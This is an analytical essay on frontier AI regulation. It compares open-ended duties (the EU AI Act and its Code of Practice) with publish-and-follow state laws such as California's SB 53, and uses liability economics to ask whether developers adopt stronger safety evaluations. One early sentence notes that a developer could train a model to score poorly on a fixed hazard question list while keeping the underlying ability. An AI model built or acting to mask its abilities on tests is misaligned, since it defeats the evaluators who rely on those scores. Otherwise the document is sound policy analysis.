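# Whether open-ended AI safety duties reward stronger methods or minimal compliance

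## What an open-ended safety duty is, and two predictions about it

An open-ended safety duty is a legal duty that sets a goal, such as keeping risk acceptable or taking appropriate measures, and lets the company choose how to meet it. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have placed such duties, or looser versions of them, on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company can use this freedom to adopt better methods as researchers develop them, or to look for the cheapest set of documents and test results that the authorities will accept. It is an open question which of these the duties reward.

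Specialists call these companies frontier AI developers, because their models match or exceed the most capable ones available. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how governments should regulate such companies, refers to a handful of them and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Legislators define the group more precisely, mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's is ten times higher, and the state puts its heaviest demands on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York and Illinois use the same two figures as California.

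Two fields of safety work are relevant here, alignment research and model evaluation. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. One well-known result is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In model evaluation, developers measure what a model can do, such as help plan a cyberattack, and how it tends to behave. One form is adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, calls for such testing, particularly before a model first goes on the market.

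A new method in either field usually begins as a research paper. A developer has taken up the method only when its staff have adapted it to the company's own models, they run it routinely before releases, and a bad result can delay a launch or lead the company to add a safeguard. Citing the paper is not enough, nor is running a new test once and reporting it in an appendix.

### One risk, two ways to regulate it

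Take the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. A legislature could tell developers to keep that risk acceptable. Or it could tell them to put a fixed list of 300 questions about dangerous biology to each model, and to release only models that answer fewer than 60 correctly. (The numbers are invented.)

The question list is a prescriptive rule. Developers know in advance what counts as passing, and an official with little training can check the score. But suppose researchers then discover that question lists are a poor measure of real danger and that a controlled trial is much better. In the trial, novices attempt laboratory work, half of them with the model's help, and the researchers compare the two groups. The trial costs far more than the list, and the rule doesn't reward a developer for running it. A developer could even train its model to do badly on those 300 questions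 without removing the underlying ability.

Under the open-ended duty, the developer can switch to the trial as soon as it becomes available, without waiting for the law to change. But it can also keep the question list, or find a shorter one, and argue that the risk is acceptable. The wording allows either until someone with authority objects.

Schuett and colleagues call the two approaches principle-based and rule-based regulation. They argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. One of their examples of a rule would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such a law would tie every developer to that technique even if researchers later found a better one. They also stress that the two approaches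 lie on a spectrum. A single law can specify exactly what information a developer must report but let the developer decide how to test.

### Which laws set a goal, and which only hold developers to their own rules

The broadest AI-specific duty now in force is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. Providers must evaluate their models with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The article sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. Until formal European standards exist, providers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in July 2025. Those that stay outside the Code must show the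 Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signatories to the Code must keep risk below an acceptable level, which each defines for itself.

Negligence law is far older and also sets a goal, which is reasonable care. No statute lists the tests an AI developer should run to meet it. A company that harms someone by taking less than reasonable care owes compensation, and a court decides after the harm what reasonable care would have been.

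American legislators twice tried to write a similar duty specifically for AI. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass harm. It would also have required specific measures, including a full shutdown capability, safety protocols in place before training began, and yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature then passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the version passed that June prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

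The amended act dropped the prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts, and she signed agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article. The new article sets no limit on risk, although a more exact limit could have answered her complaint about vagueness.

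The new article requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models the developer uses only internally. The developer decides what the thresholds are and which tests show that a model has crossed them. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework.

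This publish-and-follow design came from California, where Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a yearly independent audit of whether the developer has complied. Publish-and-follow laws are looser than a strictly open-ended duty because the developer chooses the goal as well as the method.

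Some of these duties are not yet in force. New York's framework duty, codified in *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the Illinois act takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). As of early December 2026, evidence of how developers respond to AI-specific duties in force can therefore come only from Article 55 and SB 53, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

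CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law. New York's legislators wrote in their findings that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily. This makes the effect of these laws harder to see, because a developer that publishes a framework today may only be doing what it did before.

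### The hopeful prediction

The hopeful prediction is that developers will find better safety methods if the law leaves them free to, because they know the most about their own models. Schuett and colleagues make this case most clearly. Developers employ many of the world's leading safety researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. They have also invented safety practices before, and the chapter gives the example of OpenAI's development of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Schuett and colleagues argue that a developer benefits from refining old practices and inventing "new, more efficient" ones if the law sets only a goal, but gains nothing from that investment if the law names the practice.

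However, a more efficient method may catch more harm for the same money, which would improve safety, or it may satisfy the same official for less, which could be minimal compliance. Developers are best placed to innovate, but that does not establish that a legal duty will make them do so, or make them use what they invent.

The chapter recommends combining this freedom with close oversight by regulators and outside experts, perhaps with some officials permanently stationed in company offices. It also urges governments to build up expertise quickly. It lists seven assumptions behind this advice. Besides developers' advantage in innovation, it assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. The other three assumptions are in tension. Developers' incentives diverge from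 the public interest because competition pushes them to underinvest in safety. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, yet they are still better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.

The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Judging a method is plausibly easier than devising one in general, just as an examiner can mark a proof he could not have found. But the developer also supplies most of the evidence, and a regulator who does not know that the controlled trial exists will see nothing wrong with the question list. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of their assumptions fails. It might also be better if adequate measures already existed for the law to name, or if academics and other outsiders could innovate about as well as the companies. They point out that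 American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later moved toward principles, the reverse of the order they propose for AI.

Henry Papadatos made the best-known early case for the EU's Code, and it rests on different grounds, mostly the Code's specific demands. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary published in AI Frontiers the week the Code appeared, he predicted that it would shift companies toward safer practices because it requires things that many of them were not doing. Signatories must model how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and bring in qualified external evaluators. They must also consider four categories of risk by default. Papadatos observed that no company's existing framework covered all four thoroughly; Meta's, for example, left out loss of control over a model. He counts the freedom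 that the Code leaves to companies among its gaps. He would like regulators eventually to set explicit limits, as American aviation authorities do with their ceiling of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but he concedes that AI risk management is too immature for that across the board.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends the American state laws on the grounds that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write the 300 questions into a statute, but it doesn't show what a developer will do without them.

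### The sceptical prediction

The sceptical prediction is that developers will improve their methods only until the regulator stops objecting. Safety work takes money, computing power and time before release. Once a developer's showing of adequacy (the documents and test results it uses to argue that it has met its duty) is strong enough to pass, making it stronger brings no further legal benefit. The developer therefore gains nothing from the extra work unless something else rewards it.

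People who favour the new duties also raise this worry. Schuett and colleagues say that the gap between private and public incentives could be a reason for rules, because companies cannot be trusted to decide how to comply with a broad principle, or for principles, because companies will game any rule they are given. Papadatos thought that the Code's success would depend largely on the political will and resources the Commission put into enforcement. He also doubted that fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. CSIS reports that industry prefers flexible frameworks, but adds that this need not mean companies want to do as little as possible. That is fair, because developers planning to innovate would ask for flexibility too.

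Even a developer that does only the minimum will do a great deal if the minimum is high. An expert regulator could raise the minimum by rejecting weak evidence of compliance. Liability could raise it too. The New York and Illinois acts give injured people no right to sue over violations, but both preserve remedies under other law, so a negligence claim remains possible. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers. New York's legislators said that transparency can advance competition, accountability and public trust.

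### What would count as evidence

The two predictions differ most about what developers do after a regulator accepts their evidence. If a regulator has accepted the question list, the hopeful prediction gains support when the developer moves to the costlier trial before any official asks, and lets a bad result delay a release. It gains more support if the developer does this sooner than comparable developers outside the duty, or sooner than its own habits before the duty would suggest. The sceptical prediction gains support if developers settle on the cheapest evidence that regulators have accepted so far, if they drop expensive tests and nobody objects, or if they make improvements only after an objection.

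Much of what developers do fits both predictions, including writing longer documents and switching to a cheaper test that catches the same problems as the old one. A developer may also adopt a better method for commercial reasons, since many customers want a model that is hard to misuse. In that case, it would have adopted the method without any law.

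## What the wording of current AI laws rewards

The EU's Code of Practice calls for the newest methods for measuring risk but sets a lower standard for methods of reducing it. It does not specify who decides which methods count as the newest. California's SB 53 sets no standard for methods and mainly holds developers to what they have written themselves.

The relevant part of the Code is its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which consists of explanatory recitals, ten commitments with numbered measures, a glossary and four appendices. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

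### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The glossary defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. It defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice".

In the biological weapons example, the list of 300 questions is best practice if every developer uses it and regards it as the best test available. The controlled trial with novices can be state of the art even if only one university group has run it. A clause that demands the state of the art can therefore require more than any developer now does, but one that accepts best practice can't, because developers set that level themselves and it stays low if they all keep using a weak method.

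Many clauses use neither term and call for "appropriate" measures. The glossary defines these as measures suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether they come from best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so best practice can be enough.

### Where the Code asks for the newest methods

Measures 3.2 to 3.4 require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" for evaluating the model, modelling the risk and estimating it. An appendix applies the same standard to elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or extra computing time. For elicitation, the developer must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. This minimum is useful because it does not depend on what other developers do. If criminals routinely fine-tune models to remove their safeguards, a developer that tests only the public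 version, with its safeguards intact, does not meet the minimum.

The text leaves open the choice between the question list and the trial. Measure 3.2's examples of evaluation methods include both question-and-answer sets and "human uplift studies", the usual name for trials of this kind. But evaluations must also have external validity, meaning their results are a fair guide to what happens outside the test. Once researchers have shown that question lists predict real danger poorly, a developer that relies on the list alone will struggle to meet that condition.

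Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its model report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for calling the risk acceptable. One listed ground is a development that materially improves the state of the art of evaluation methods. The update must be based on a full new risk assessment. This is probably the Code's clearest instruction to adopt a new method without waiting for an official to ask.

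The requirement for risk estimation is weaker than it first appears, because the method must be state of the art but the estimate can be qualitative. The Code gives the single word "moderate" as an example of a risk score.

The rules on safety margins also reward better measurement. Before deciding that a risk is acceptable, a developer must allow for the limits of its tests, including the chance that they failed to bring out the model's full abilities. A more exact test should justify a narrower margin, which could let the developer release a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. However, the margin only has to be "appropriate", so a developer with a crude test may argue for a narrow one anyway.

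Under the recital on innovation, the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art. A more efficient method also counts as an advance, and merits consideration for wider adoption, if the provider can show that it achieves "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". This condition partly answers the worry that "more efficient" may just mean cheaper. But a recital guides interpretation and does not create a separate duty to innovate.

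Finally, when developers rely on a best practice, a state-of-the-art method or a more innovative one to follow the Code, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their reasons for choosing it. A developer that chose the question list over the trial should be able to explain why. But it hands over the explanation only if the AI Office asks, and it may wait until then to compile the material.

### Where the Code accepts less

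The largest concession concerns safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against people trying to defeat them, but it does not require them to be state of the art. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief published a week after the Code, incorrectly says that it does.

Most alignment methods fall under Measure 5.1, since its examples include changing a model's behaviour through fine-tuning. The wording therefore gives developers a firmer reason to adopt new evaluation research than new alignment research. Two other passages narrow this gap. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. Developers must also use state-of-the-art techniques to test whether their safeguards work, to the extent that their case for release depends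 on those safeguards. A developer has to repair or replace an old safeguard that a strong test shows to be failing, but Measure 5.1 does not clearly require a better one if the old one passes.

The same recital makes an exception for a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This is sensible for a model that fails even easy biology questions, because a costly trial would add nothing. But the developer is the first to judge what is conclusive, and a weak test can look conclusive to someone who has not run a stronger one.

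Measure 4.1 leaves more to the developer, because each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk. Signatories usually define this level through a series of tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must lie above the model's current level, and the developer must justify how they keep risk acceptable. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, saw this as progress. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code was published, Campos (2025) pointed out that no company was systematically announcing in advance, for all its risks, the score at which it would stop. Even so, a developer that sets a tier high can release a more dangerous model before its stricter safeguards apply, and the measure gives it no legal benefit for setting the tier lower.

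The Code exempts a developer from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. When another company publishes a powerful model for download, the commitment can stop applying to every weaker model on the market, regardless of their developers' own efforts.

### A slightly changed model

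The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is likely to matter more often, because developers release many versions of their models. Suppose a developer has put a model called Alpha through the full assessment, sent its report to the AI Office and released it. Some months later it wants to release Beta, a faster and cheaper version. Alpha scored 70 on a test of general ability and 40 on a test of dangerous biology. Beta scores 69 and 40. (The models and scores are invented.)

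The developer must first show that Alpha qualifies as a "safe reference model". It qualifies because it has completed the full process, the developer knows it well from having built it, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then show three things about Beta. First, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for Beta to cause the harm in question. Second, Beta scores no higher than Alpha on light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably make Beta materially more dangerous. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and explain all of this in Beta's model report.

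The developer makes this case separately for each risk. If Beta scored 55 in dangerous biology, it would probably lose the exemption for biological weapons but might keep it for cyberattacks. If Beta qualifies for the exemption on every risk, the developer's duties change as follows.

| Duty | More capable new model | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators before release | Yes, unless the developer searches and finds none qualified | No |
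| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Yes | No |
| Updated report to the AI Office at least every six months | Yes, if among the developer's most capable and still changing | No |
| Published summary of the model report | Yes, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No |
| Model report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, with the case for similarity |
| Identifying risks and monitoring the model after release | Yes | Yes |

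The developer also saves on its own testing, because the Code says that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

Campos defended the exemption using Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and demonstrates that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it has little left to do for the other two if it applies similar safeguards. Most of the effort then goes to the model that poses the greatest danger. This argument is good for a family of models released together but weaker for a long series of small changes, because light benchmarks measure ability much better than tendencies such as deceiving users. The last condition covers tendencies, but it refers to *known* differences, and a developer that looks less hard will know of fewer. Outside evaluators might have found the differences the developer missed, but they no longer have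 a guaranteed role.

The exemption can also discourage the developer from reassessing Alpha. If the developer runs the new controlled trial on Alpha and finds a serious danger, Alpha loses its status as a reference model. The developer then has six months to find another reference for Beta and any other version that relied on Alpha, or to complete the work it had skipped. Measure 7.6 creates some pressure to reassess, since better evaluation methods can oblige the developer to reopen Alpha's assessment. Which clause has more influence probably depends on whether anyone outside the company notices the better method.

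Models already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references without going through its process. A new model that outscores them does not qualify for this shortcut, so the shortcut should matter less each year.

### Who decides what is state of the art

The developer picks a method, calls it state of the art and keeps its reasons on file. The AI Office can then disagree, but the Code gives no procedure for settling the disagreement. If the developer's judgment is final in practice, the difference between state of the art and best practice disappears, and so does most of the pressure in Measures 3.2 to 3.4 to adopt stronger methods.

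Campos expected the AI Office to update what counts as state of the art "every now and then". In a statement issued with the final text, the Code's drafters asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. They also warned that nobody in the AI Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development. Article 56 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires the office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate", but sets no deadline.

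The fullest attempt to fill the gap is *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a 2026 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a policy organisation. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues found that neither the AI Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify as state of the art, how to judge competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. The seventeen authors include Marta Ziosi, who helped lead the work on the chapter, and Henry Papadatos, who had welcomed the Code in 2025.

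Their answer is that experts as a whole should establish the state of the art, including academics, civil society groups and independent specialists. They propose three criteria:

- *Availability:* developers can feasibly adopt the measure now, so it is more than an aspiration.
- *Proportionality:* the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden.
- *Verifiability:* people outside the company can check the claims made for it.

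Anyone could submit a method. The AI Office would assess it, with help from the Scientific Panel of independent experts where necessary, and announce the result. The Future Society's summary of the memo (2026) also recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. A taskforce of signatories currently passes such information to providers, and the register would extend it to everyone else.

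Even a method that most developers have never heard of could become binding in this way. The glossary already allows this, since the forefront of research need not be in commercial use, and the memo would make it practical. A university group could publish the controlled trial, another group could reproduce it, and the AI Office could add the method to the register. The register would not be law, but a signatory that had promised evaluations "at least" at the state of the art would find it hard to ignore an entry. Without some such announcement, a developer can plausibly argue that it did not know of the method, or that experts had not yet accepted it.

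The availability criterion doesn't solve the problem of secret methods. Under the memo, a developer could sometimes disclose only part of a method, for example where publishing a test would help people defeat it. But other developers can't adopt a method without enough detail. A developer may also prefer not to submit its best method if registering it would oblige the developer to keep using it on every later model (the ratchet effect).

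Proportionality could let developers reject a stronger method because it costs more. The Future Society describes a proportionate measure as one at the "optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Suppose the question list costs €50,000 and identifies four out of ten dangerous models, while the trial costs €2 million and identifies eight. If no other method does better at either price, both are on the frontier, and the criterion favours neither. The Future Society also says in its memo that where risks are uncertain or elevated, precaution justifies more demanding measures even at greater cost. That favours the trial for biological weapons. But a developer that has used only the question list may report a low risk and cite that result to argue that the trial would be disproportionate.

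The Code gives less weight to cost than the memo does. Its glossary defines the state of the art without mentioning burden, and its recital on proportionality compares the effort with the risk, not with the developer's budget. Adding a cost criterion makes the standard more realistic and probably easier to enforce, but it also gives developers an argument based on cost that the glossary does not provide.

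Requiring verifiable evidence can also slow the adoption of new methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world remains limited. A new method would need reproducible evidence to qualify as state of the art, whereas an old one counts as best practice merely because developers accept it.

### What following the Code protects a developer from

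Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*), only following a formal European standard, written at the Commission's request, gives a company a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must then treat the company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Following a code merely helps a developer "to demonstrate compliance". The Code's own statement of objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Commentators nevertheless often say that following the Code brings the presumption. Papadatos wrote this in AI Frontiers, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) repeats it.

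With a presumption of compliance, a developer could stop once the question list satisfied the Code, and officials would have to prove that this was not enough. Without one, the AI Office can still conclude that the developer has not met Article 55, which separately requires evaluation tools that reflect the state of the art.

In practice, signatories do get some protection. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models*, the Commission has said that the Code provides no presumption, but that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to it. Soder and Prović expected companies that stay outside the Code to face greater scrutiny. A developer with an unusual approach therefore has a reason to fit it into the Code's categories, even if the approach is better than what the Code describes.

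### SB 53 and rules that developers write themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require the framework to reach the state of the art or any other level. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

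Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored the act (SB 53) against ten principles on a four-level scale. It gave safety a 1, for "vague", and no principle scored above 2, for "partial". It noted that the act provides no power to prohibit deployment and does not require independent audits. Some of the low scores reflect demanding criteria, which include matters such as data quality that SB 53 was not meant to regulate. The analysis also describes the act as merely requiring developers to disclose their intentions, but the act requires them to carry out what they publish.

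That duty also makes ambitious promises risky. One developer might promise a controlled trial with at least 100 novices before every major release, while another promises only the evaluations it considers suitable. If both skip the trial, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking its own. The safest course is to run the trial but leave it out of the framework. SB 53 thus rewards modest promises more than modest testing, but a developer that has promised little can also drop the trial later without breaking its framework.

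A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Campos described one such change, made before the act existed. He said Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, probably because protecting against its own staff was harder than it had expected. He preferred this to a broken commitment, but thought the company should have said so openly. Measure 6.1 of the Code requires every signatory's security goal to cover insiders, so a signatory cannot drop them by editing its framework. SB 53 requires developers to describe their cybersecurity, but Stanford Law School observed that it does not specify which attackers they must be able to stop.

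## Economic models of a developer deciding how much safety work to do

A developer that can comply with a cheap method has a financial reason to use a stronger one only if the stronger method saves or earns it more than the extra cost. Economists have analysed such choices since the 1970s, usually with drivers, railways and restaurants as examples. Much of their work also applies to AI developers, though some of its assumptions fit them badly.

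### A simple model

Suppose a developer relies on the list of 300 biology questions and is considering the controlled trial with novices. Switching to the trial pays if

F·Δp + s·ΔH > Δc

where Δ means a change, and

- F is the penalty if the regulator rejects the developer's showing of adequacy, including any sales it loses as a result;
- Δp is the fall in the chance of rejection when the developer switches to the trial;
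- ΔH is the fall in expected harm to other people, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability;
- s is the share of that harm that the developer expects to pay for;
- Δc is the extra cost of the trial.

These figures are invented and in millions of dollars. The trial costs 2 to run. It also has a one-in-five chance of revealing a danger and delaying the launch, which would cost 40, so the expected extra cost is 2 + 8 = 10. The trial lowers expected harm by 25, and the penalty is 50. Society gains 15 if the developer runs the trial, so a well-designed law would lead the developer to run it.

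If the regulator is an expert, its staff would reject the question list 30% of the time and the trial 5% of the time, so Δp is 0.25. The trial then saves the developer 12.5 in expected penalties, more than its cost of 10, so the developer adopts it even if no victim ever sues.

A regulator who can barely tell the methods apart might reject the list 4% of the time and the trial 2% of the time. The trial then saves only 1 in expected penalties, so the other 9 has to come from liability. Since 9 is 36% of 25, the trial pays only if the developer expects to bear more than 36% of the harm.

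Officials can't make up for a lack of expertise by being strict. If they reject half of all showings at random, developers face a high risk of rejection, but the trial brings no advantage because Δp is zero. Larger fines can partly make up for limited expertise. With a Δp of 0.02 and no liability, the trial is worth running once the penalty exceeds $500 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far below that, and is less than the cost of the trial even if the trial removed all risk of a penalty. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would be enough if the developer expected the Commission to impose it.

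Commercial reasons for running the trial lower Δc. So does its appeal to employees who want safer models whatever the law requires.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. If every victim sues and wins, the share of the harm it pays, s, equals 1, and the trial saves the developer 25. Under negligence, the developer pays only if a court finds that it took less than "due care", so s depends on the method it used.

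*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economic theory, shows that in the basic case strict liability and negligence lead to the same care if courts set due care at the level that minimises the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Strict liability therefore does not always produce more care. Here, courts would require the trial, and the developer would run it under either rule.

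Negligence and strict liability have different effects when courts misjudge the best level of care. If a court would accept the question list as due care, negligence gives the developer no reason to switch methods, because it owes nothing with either one. Under negligence, courts must also work out what the best level of care was and what the developer actually did, whereas under strict liability they need only observe the harm and who caused it. This is a considerable advantage for strict liability in a field where the best test may be a few months old.

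Negligence also does little to limit how often people do something risky, and good judges can't easily fix this. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the standard example of a driver who always drives carefully. Careful driving still causes some accidents, but the driver owes nothing for them and so ignores them when deciding how many miles to drive. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for them and would skip some less important trips. An AI developer makes a comparable decision when it chooses how many models to release and how widely.

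The same gap affects research. Shavell points out that negligence fails for any conduct that courts would struggle to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. A court can ask whether a developer ran a trial that others had already published, but would find it much harder to decide whether the developer should have spent another $20 million looking for a better one. Even when negligence works well, it therefore rewards adopting known methods more than inventing new ones, which weakens the hopeful prediction.

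American developers mostly face negligence liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that strict liability covers some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Courts could conceivably add frontier AI development to these activities, but they are reluctant to add new ones. They might also classify AI models as products, which would subject developers to stricter rules in some states.

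Several obstacles lower s under either rule. Victims must connect their injury to the developer's conduct, but if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Courts may also treat misuse by a third party as unforeseeable. The textbook remedy is to raise damages to make up for the cases in which the developer escapes liability. If victims can trace only one harm in five to the developer, Shavell's formula multiplies the damages by five.

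### Uncertain standards

In the models so far, the developer knows what the court would demand, but under an open-ended duty it usually doesn't. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, studied how a profit-seeking firm responds to this uncertainty and found two opposite effects. A careless firm may escape liability, which reduces its incentive to take care. But extra care also lowers the chance that the firm has to pay damages, which can lead it to take too much care.

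The example can show both effects. Suppose expected harm is 60 with the question list and 35 with the trial. The table shows what the developer expects to pay victims under different rules. The figures are again invented and in millions.

| Rule, and chance that a court holds the developer liable | Payments with the list | Payments with the trial | Saving from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always liable | 60 | 35 | 25 |
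| Negligence, court accepts the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligence, court demands the trial | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Negligence, 50% with the list and 10% with the trial | 30 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
| Negligence, 10% with the list and 8% with the trial | 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

If the trial lowers the chance of an adverse decision from 50% to 10%, the developer would spend up to 26.5 on it, slightly more than the 25 of harm it prevents. If the trial lowers the chance only from 10% to 8%, the developer refuses to spend 10 on it. Vagueness alone therefore doesn't determine whether a developer does too much or too little. As with the regulator, the result depends mostly on how far the stronger method changes the chance of an adverse decision.

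Calfee and Craswell find that too little care is most likely when the right level of risk is close to zero, which makes their result particularly relevant to catastrophic risk. Suppose the right chance of a disaster is one in a million, but a court might tolerate anything up to one in a thousand. A developer that cuts the chance from two in a million to one in a million has done something valuable but barely changed its chance of losing in court.

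The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. In the table, a negligent developer pays for all the harm. If it paid only for the harm beyond what a careful developer would have caused, a small lapse would cost it little, and uncertainty could then lead it to take too little care but not too much. Calfee and Craswell also derive the fixed fine that would lead a firm to take the right level of care. This fine equals the harm that a little more care prevents, divided by the resulting fall in the chance of punishment. In the regulator example, it is 25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 with the expert and 25 ÷ 0.02 = 1,250 with the regulator who can barely tell the methods apart.

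More recent work is more favorable to vague standards. In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) consider firms that differ in how much it costs them to take care. When the required level of care is clear, firms with very different costs all take just that much. When it is uncertain, a bit more care always lowers the chance of liability a bit further, so firms with low costs take more care than the rest. A developer with its own biology laboratory might run the trial under a vague duty but would not under a clear rule that accepted the question list.

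They also describe an effect that works through firms' beliefs. A firm that knows its own costs but not those of other firms will guess that the others are somewhat like itself. A developer that finds the trial cheap will therefore suspect that a court would consider the trial reasonable, and will prepare for a stricter standard than a developer that finds it expensive. This probably matters less for frontier developers than for ordinary drivers, because the developers watch one another closely and employ good lawyers.

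Firms may dislike uncertainty even where it improves their conduct. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), more uncertainty harms firms when authorities are more likely to pursue larger departures from what the law requires than smaller ones. This gives developers a reason to welcome a document like the Code of Practice, which narrows what officials might object to.

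### When courts follow industry custom

Courts often judge whether a firm took enough care by what the rest of its industry does. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this practice disadvantages innovators and favours firms that copy conventional technology. A firm that copies can easily defend itself by pointing to common practice, while an innovator has to persuade a judge or jury that its unfamiliar method was at least as good.

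A regulator who relies on custom could have the same effect. Suppose officials know the question list well and are 5 percentage points more likely to reject the trial than the list. Δp is then −0.05, switching adds 2.5 to expected penalties, and the trial is worthwhile only if the developer expects to pay for more than half of the harm. The developer could avoid this problem by running both tests, since the list costs little. Such a regulator therefore discourages innovation most where a new method has to replace the old one, as when a developer can train a model in only one of two ways.

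American courts need not accept industry custom as a defence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on barges that sank in a storm. Their tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. In the passage Whitney reproduces for an economics course, the court noted that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but it still refused to treat the general practice as sufficient because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

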